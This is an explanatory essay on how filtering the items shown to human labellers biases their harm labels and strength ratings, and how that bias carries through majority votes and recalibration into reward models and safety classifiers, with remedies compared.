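Developers often ask several people to label the same item and keep the majority answer. This works well when people make different mistakes. But a filter changes the comparisons that all of them see, so they may err in the same direction, and a vote can't remove a mistake that most of the voters share.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) traces such mistakes from individual people to the majority answer, and then to a neural network trained on the labels. Participants sorted images of white blood cells into blasts and other cells, as in Lyu's experiment.

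### When a majority vote adds errors

Epping and colleagues first reanalysed a 2021 experiment. After some practice, the students in it got no feedback, but they knew the share of blasts in each block of images. When 10% of the images showed blasts, the students missed 51.1% of the blasts on average. The team drew seven answers at random for each image and took the majority. In most conditions, the majority made fewer errors than a single student. At 10% prevalence, however, it missed more blasts than a single student, and the miss rate rose with each increase from one voter to three, five and seven.

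Three voters are enough to show why. If each of them independently misses a blast with probability m, the majority misses it when all three do or when exactly two do:

M = m³ + 3m²(1 − m)

When each person's miss rate m is 0.511, the majority's miss rate M is 0.133 + 0.383 = 0.516, slightly worse than one person's. The majority misses 22% when m is 0.30 and 65% when m is 0.60. Voting moves the miss rate further from 50%, so it helps only when each person misses less than half the time.

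An average miss rate below 50% doesn't guarantee that majority voting helps, because some harmful outputs are harder to spot than others. Suppose half of the harmful outputs are blatant and half are subtle, and each reviewer misses 10% of the blatant ones and 70% of the subtle ones, or 40% overall. A majority vote of three reviewers requires three times as many labels, yet it misses 3% of the blatant ones and 78% of the subtle ones, or 41% overall.

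### From gold items to a trained network

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an image-labelling app that, like the one in Wolfe's melanoma experiment, offers cash prizes. Two thirds of the images were ordinary work without feedback, and 20% of these showed blasts. The other third were gold items, which came with feedback and determined the prizes. Blasts made up 20% of the gold items for about half of the 290 participants and 50% for the others. In each group, about half the participants answered yes or no, and the others gave the probability that the cell was a blast.

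People who saw more blasts among the gold items missed fewer blasts in the ordinary images but also raised more false alarms. This was a context effect, since the ordinary images had the same mix in every condition.

The table gives error rates on the ordinary images when 20% of the gold items were blasts. For the group labels, the team combined nine people's answers and counted a result above 50% as "blast".

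| Labels | Blasts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, yes or no | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, probability | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, probability after individual recalibration | 58% | about 3% |
| Nine people, yes or no | 28% | under 3% |
| Nine people, after individual recalibration | about 55% | under 3% |
| Nine people, after individual and group recalibration | about 9% | about 3% |

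Asking for probabilities made little difference to a single person's miss rate, but averaging nine people's probabilities missed far fewer blasts than taking a vote among nine people. A vote counts both "45% likely" and "5% likely" as "no", while an average preserves the difference between them.

Recalibration replaces each probability p with a corrected value f:

ln(f/(1−f)) = α ln(p/(1−p)) + β

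A larger α spreads the answers apart, and a larger β raises all of them. With both at 2, for instance, an answer of 30% becomes 58% and an answer of 10% becomes 8%. Epping and colleagues chose the α and β that best fitted the gold items, whose right answers they knew, and then applied the correction to the ordinary images.

When the team corrected each person separately, misses rose from 35–40% to 58%. Epping and colleagues suggest that each person saw too few gold items for a stable correction. The error rates suggest that even an accurate correction could raise misses. When only a fifth of cells are blasts, a person who is unsure should usually give a probability below 50%, so an accurate correction turns many hesitant "yes" answers into "no". Among 1,000 cells, 200 of them blasts, one person's original answers produce roughly 75 misses and 100 false alarms. After individual recalibration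 they produce 116 misses and 24 false alarms, so total errors fall from about 175 to 140.

Averaging these cautious answers also fails to combine the evidence behind them. Suppose three people each correctly put the chance of a blast at 40%, twice the usual 20%. If each has noticed a different sign, the signs together justify about 83%, but the average is still 40%. In the experiment, about three quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were in fact blasts. Recalibrating the group's averages raised most of these above 50%, which cut misses to 9%. The team did not report the effect of group recalibration without the individual step.

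Finally, the team trained image-recognition networks on the labels and tested them on new images. Networks trained on the yes-or-no labels missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the 28% that the labels missed. Networks trained on the fully recalibrated labels missed the fewest. So most of the human error reached the networks, and recalibrating the labels reduced the networks' error too. But the networks' probabilities were less accurate than those in their training labels, whichever labels the team used.

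This is the best evidence that a bias from the mix of items can persist through both a vote and training. However, it comes from single images, and the experiment changed the gold items while keeping the ordinary work the same, which is the opposite of what a triage filter does. The gold items and the ordinary images were also random halves of one collection, so a correction that worked on one half was likely to work on the other. If a developer chooses gold items because everyone agrees on them, the correction may not work on the doubtful outputs in the contractor's queue.

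### What balanced gold items cost

Signal detection theory predicts that using gold items to reduce misses will also lead reviewers to mark more harmless outputs as harmful. Suppose 200 of 1,000 outputs are harmful and a reviewer's d′ is 2. She misses 76 harmful outputs and wrongly marks 36 harmless ones if she uses the criterion that suits 20% prevalence. If balanced gold items move her fully to the criterion that suits 50%, she misses 32 harmful outputs and wrongly marks 127 harmless ones.

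She finds 44 more harmful outputs and raises 91 more false alarms. That is worthwhile if a miss is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm, but she is no better at telling harmful outputs from harmless ones. Group recalibration did better in the blast experiment because it used information that was lost in the vote. It cut misses from 28% to 9% while false alarms stayed near 3%.

### Strength ratings in a reward model

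When the contractor compares two answers, the filter probably changes few of her picks, but it may well change her strength ratings. Those ratings affect the reward model only if the developer uses them in training.

One way to use them is a margin loss. The penalty for a pair in which the judge picked A becomes:

−log σ(rA − rB − m)

Here σ(x) is 1/(1+exp(−x)), the Bradley–Terry formula, and the margin m is larger for stronger ratings. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for its four labels, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". It also tried a smaller set of margins, from 1 to 0.

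Suppose the reward model scores A one point above B. The contractor used to rate A "slightly better" than B, which gives a margin of 1, but after the filter she rates it "much better", which gives a margin of 3. The table also includes a method from *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) that multiplies the ordinary penalty by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength rating.

| Training rule | Penalty if "slightly better" | Penalty if "much better" |
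|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Margin of 1 or 3 | 0.69 | 2.13 |
| Penalty multiplied by 1 or 3 | 0.31 | 0.94 |

Training has to widen the score difference from 1 to 3 before the margin penalty falls back to 0.69. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this raises the predicted share of judges who pick A from 73% to 95%, even though no judge has changed their choice. If an AI labels the easy pairs by the old standard, a small gap between two answers in the contractor's queue could get the same margin as the gap between a sound answer and a dangerous one.

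This route from the filter to the reward model is an inference. No published experiment seems to have filtered people's pairs, measured the change in their strength ratings and trained a reward model on the result. Meta's tests suggest that the effect on rankings would be small. The reward model matched human picks 62.5% of the time with no margin, 63.0% with small margins and 62.9% with large ones. But the margins pushed scores towards the extremes, and Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to this. Inflated ratings might therefore distort the size of the rewards more than their order.

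Meta's data also give some reason to doubt that judges fully adjust to a narrower range. The company collected comparisons in 14 weekly batches while its chat model improved, so the two answers in a pair became more alike. The share of pairs rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, and the share rated "significantly better" fell. If annotators had stretched their labels to fit each new range, those shares should have stayed about the same. Annotators may still have adjusted partially. In the invented example, the contractor's overall use of "much better" fell from 45% to 24% even though she had widened the label. Meta was also adding new annotators during this period, which makes the trend harder to interpret.

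Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3, and Liu and colleagues trained their reward models with the plain formula, but some published methods still use strength ratings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a margin as a way to improve a Bradley–Terry reward model. *HelpSteer2-Preference* argues for giving strong preferences more weight because labelling errors are more common among slight ones. That argument would weaken if a filter led judges to call answers "much better" when the gap was small. Some developers avoid human strength ratings. For the reward model INF-ORM, GPT-4o decided how much better the chosen answer was, according to *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026).

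Another approach is to learn what the labels mean. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that developers choose margins by intuition. Their method estimates the cutoffs between labels along with the scores. For example, if s is the score difference and the cutoffs for "better" are 1 and 2, the probability of that label is σ(2 − s) − σ(1 − s), which is 24% when s is 1.5.

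The method uses one set of cutoffs for all the data. If a developer mixed ratings from before and after a filter, the learned cutoffs would presumably fall between the two standards. The developer could instead estimate separate cutoffs for each queue and use some shared pairs to link them. Afsharrad and colleagues did not test this.

Strength ratings can also matter when the training formula ignores them, because some developers drop ties or slight preferences before training. Wang and colleagues, for example, dropped ties. If the filter makes the contractor less willing to call a given pair a tie, more near-random picks will enter the training data.

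### Could the errors feed on themselves?

The contractor's labels may help retrain the AI that decides which pairs she sees next. Suppose the filter sends her every pair whose scores differ by less than 1, and her inflated strength ratings lead the next reward model to make every score difference 50% larger. A pair that used to differ by 0.8 now differs by 1.2, so the filter removes it. On the old scale, the cutoff has fallen from 1 to 0.67, and another such round would lower it to 0.44. The range of differences she sees would shrink each time, which might inflate her ratings further.

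The rater's choices would counteract this, because if people still split almost evenly on a pair, those choices pull its two scores back together. With the plain Bradley–Terry loss, the loop would therefore have little score difference to amplify.

Harm labels could start a more direct feedback loop. If reviewers often miss one rare kind of harm, a classifier trained on their labels may learn to treat it as harmless. The classifier would then flag fewer examples for review, so reviewers would see that kind of harm even less often and probably miss more of it.

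No published experiment seems to have run either loop with people whose queue depended on their own earlier labels. The closest systems select items in rounds, but could not reveal a shift in people's standards. Xu and colleagues retrained their reward model over five rounds and found that spreading the human labels over several rounds gave up to 4.2% better results than collecting them all at once. The selection could not influence the labels, because they came from existing datasets. The method also repeats each human label four times in the training data, which might matter in a live version because any shared bias would count four times too.

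Liu and colleagues ran eight rounds of labelling. In each round, they looked for pairs similar to those the reward model had got wrong. Language models labelled most of these pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples, so one human judgment could influence many AI labels. The resulting reward models did very well on standard benchmarks, but the team did not test whether its annotators' standards changed between rounds.

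Glickman and Sharot (2024) found a different kind of loop in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They asked 50 people whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. The right answer was "sad" half the time, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A network trained on their answers classified 65% of the groups as sad. New participants then judged each group, saw the network's answer and could change their own. The answers they gave before seeing the network's rose from about 50% "sad" to 61% by the last block. When participants saw other people's answers instead, their bias did not grow.

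The result for the network is more relevant, because these participants learned from the AI's answers, while the contractor sees only the pairs it sends her. The network exaggerated the human bias, whereas Epping's networks missed slightly fewer blasts than their labels did. Label noise may explain the difference. Glickman and Sharot's network reproduced a bias of 3 percentage points when trained on otherwise accurate labels, but answered "sad" every time when trained on random labels with the same bias. Epping's labels combined nine people's answers, which removes much of the noise, while Glickman and Sharot used single answers that were right only 63% of the time. Labels on close pairs are also noisy, so a slight but consistent preference, such as one for longer answers, might grow in training.

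Some evidence comes from a working system. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta checks chat agents that serve companies' customers. An AI judge and a human reviewer label each sampled conversation separately. If they disagree, another reviewer sees both labels and the AI's reasoning and decides. Meta uses these decisions to help revise its guidelines, its gold items and the AI judge. The reviewers who settle disagreements are in a similar position to the contractor, because they see only cases where the AI and a colleague disagreed.

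Over four and a half months, both the AI judge and the first reviewers came closer to labels that expert auditors had checked, then levelled off, so the loop did not obviously degrade anyone's judgment. Later, the first reviewers' labels stopped differing from the auditors' at all. Luo and Gao take this to mean that the audit no longer measured anything, not that the reviewers had become perfect. The reviewers, the AI judge and the auditors all relied on the same guidelines and reference labels, so a shift in standards that affected all of them would be hard to detect.

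Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, argues that errors compound when people approve an AI's proposals too readily and developers then use those approvals to train or calibrate an AI judge. Dietz does not test this with an experiment, and the contractor's version of the problem would arise even if she saw no AI proposals.

### Why reweighting is not enough

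When a sample contains too many items of one kind, the standard statistical correction is to weight each label in proportion to the number of items it represents. This can undo a selection effect but not a context effect.

In the earlier example, the contractor called 40 of 50 lopsided pairs and 5 of 50 close ones "much better", or 45% overall. Suppose the developer now sends her all the close pairs and a random 5 of the lopsided ones, and counts each lopsided label ten times. If her standards are unchanged, she should call about 4 of those 5 lopsided pairs "much better", which count as 40. Adding the 5 close pairs she rates the same way gives 45 out of a weighted total of 100, or 45% again.

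If the filter has led her to label 12 of the close pairs "much better", the same calculation gives 52%. The weights change only how much each label counts, so they can't restore the label she would have given before the filtering. They also don't help if the filter removes every lopsided pair, because the developer then has no labels for those pairs to weight.

A more elaborate correction runs into the same difficulty. Luo and Gao use a formula that relates the share of items a judge marks, y, to the true share, p:

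y = FPR + (TPR − FPR)p

TPR is the share of harmful outputs that the judge marks as harmful, and FPR is the share of harmless outputs that the judge marks as harmful. A developer who knows both can work out p, the share of all outputs that are harmful, from the share that the judge marks. Suppose a reviewer marks 84% of harmful outputs and 16% of harmless ones in a test set where half the outputs are harmful. In her real queue, where 20% are harmful, she becomes more reluctant to mark outputs and marks only 62% of harmful ones and 4.5% of harmless ones. She therefore marks 0.62 × 0.2 + 0.045 × 0.8, or 16% of the queue. With the rates from the test set, the formula gives p = (0.16 − 0.16)/(0.84 − 0.16) = 0, so the developer would conclude that the queue contains no harmful outputs.

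Luo and Gao warn that the formula needs stable error rates, and recommend measuring them again whenever the traffic or the guidelines change. With rates from the current queue, the developer would get the right total of 20%. But the total would not identify which harmful outputs she had let through, and a reward model or safety classifier learns from the individual labels.

### What each remedy changes

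Five remedies act on different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | What it changes | Best evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random share of unfiltered pairs | Restores the range and a little of the ranking | Theory, and experiments with dots | Human time on easy pairs |
| Clear anchor pairs at both extremes | Restores the range | Experiments with dots | Few extra judgments, but people may come to recognise the pairs |
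| A chosen mix of gold items | Moves the criterion through feedback | Field experiment with blood cells | Items with known answers, and more false alarms |
| Fixed reference examples | Keeps the same comparison in view | Indirect, from translation scores | Time to write and reread them |
| Recalibration | Corrects the labels afterwards | Field experiment with blood cells | Known answers and several labels per item |

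Range-frequency theory suggests that including a small random share of pairs from the full mix would remove much of the shift. The contractor's gap of 3 has a J of 0.30 in the full mix and 0.78 after the filter. If a tenth of her pairs came from the full mix, J would fall to about 0.53, removing about half of the shift. If half her pairs did, J would still be about 0.43.

Most of those extra labels would add little to training. On HH-RLHF, Xu and colleagues' targeted labels raised accuracy about 16 times as much per label as randomly chosen ones, and on TL;DR about 5 times. But a random share would also let the developer correct selection effects by reweighting and check whether the AI's confident labels are right. For that check, Xu and colleagues had people review fewer than 0.1% of all pairs. In a set of 100,000 pairs with 6,000 human labels, this would add fewer than 100 clear pairs,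 probably too few to remind the contractor of the full range.

Clear anchor pairs restore the range more efficiently. A close-pair queue already contains near-ties, so the developer needs to add only pairs in which one output is clearly better. For harm judgments, the developer may need both clearly harmless and blatantly harmful outputs. These anchors are meant to correct a shift, unlike the close anchor pairs in the direct test, which only measure it. Levari's dot experiments suggest that extending the range works, but Lechler and Balić's speech tests show that the choice of anchor can distort the scores. A developer should therefore keep the anchors fixed and use several kinds, so that raters don't judge every output against the same flaw.

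Choosing the mix of gold items suits harm judgments better than comparisons, because gold items need right answers. It also takes a lot of work. In the blast experiment, people judged one gold item for every two ordinary images, though a short burst of frequent targets might need fewer. Epping and colleagues recommend one set of gold items for giving feedback, with a mix chosen to counteract misses, and another for measuring performance, with a realistic mix. To measure performance, Meta hides gold items in its reviewers' ordinary work. Luo and Gao report that after a drop in quality led to an investigation, the share of knowledge gaps that the process caught rose from 24% to 81%. Several things changed at once, so the gold items may explain only part of the rise.

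Fixed reference examples might help with strength ratings, where nobody can supply a right answer. The contractor's screen could always show one example of a "slightly better" pair and one of a "much better" pair. Levari's warnings and instructions to be consistent did not stop people's standards from moving, but an example, unlike an instruction, gives the judge something to compare with. The small context effect among Zouhar's translators, who had a description for each part of the scale, is encouraging. But nobody seems to have tested whether examples on the screen can counteract the effect of judging close pairs for months.

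Recalibration has the strongest result of the five, but only for a yes-or-no category with known answers. For strength ratings, the developer could use the contractor's own labels from before the filter as the reference, and have her rate some of the same close pairs again to see how far each label had moved.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses a similar method to detect changes in AI judges. The AI judge regularly rescores a fixed set of items, and Li compares its scores with human labels that never change. Only a change in the judge can alter the gap between the scores and the labels, even if the product under test gets better or worse. The method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs where Li replaced one version of the judge with another, and in 110 of 120 runs where Li gave the judge a stricter prompt.

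Li also found that an ordinary significance test, repeated every time a new score arrived, raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li's test accounts for repeated checking, and a manager who tracks the contractor's ratings daily would need a test that does the same. People are harder to monitor than AI judges, though. The contractor may remember the repeated pairs and copy her old answers, which would hide a change in how she labels everything else.

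For comparisons, a developer can avoid much of the problem by training on picks alone, as Liu and colleagues did. This requires no extra data and probably loses little accuracy, since Meta gained only half a point from using margins. It would not help with harm labels, or with pairs where the filter changed the contractor's pick.
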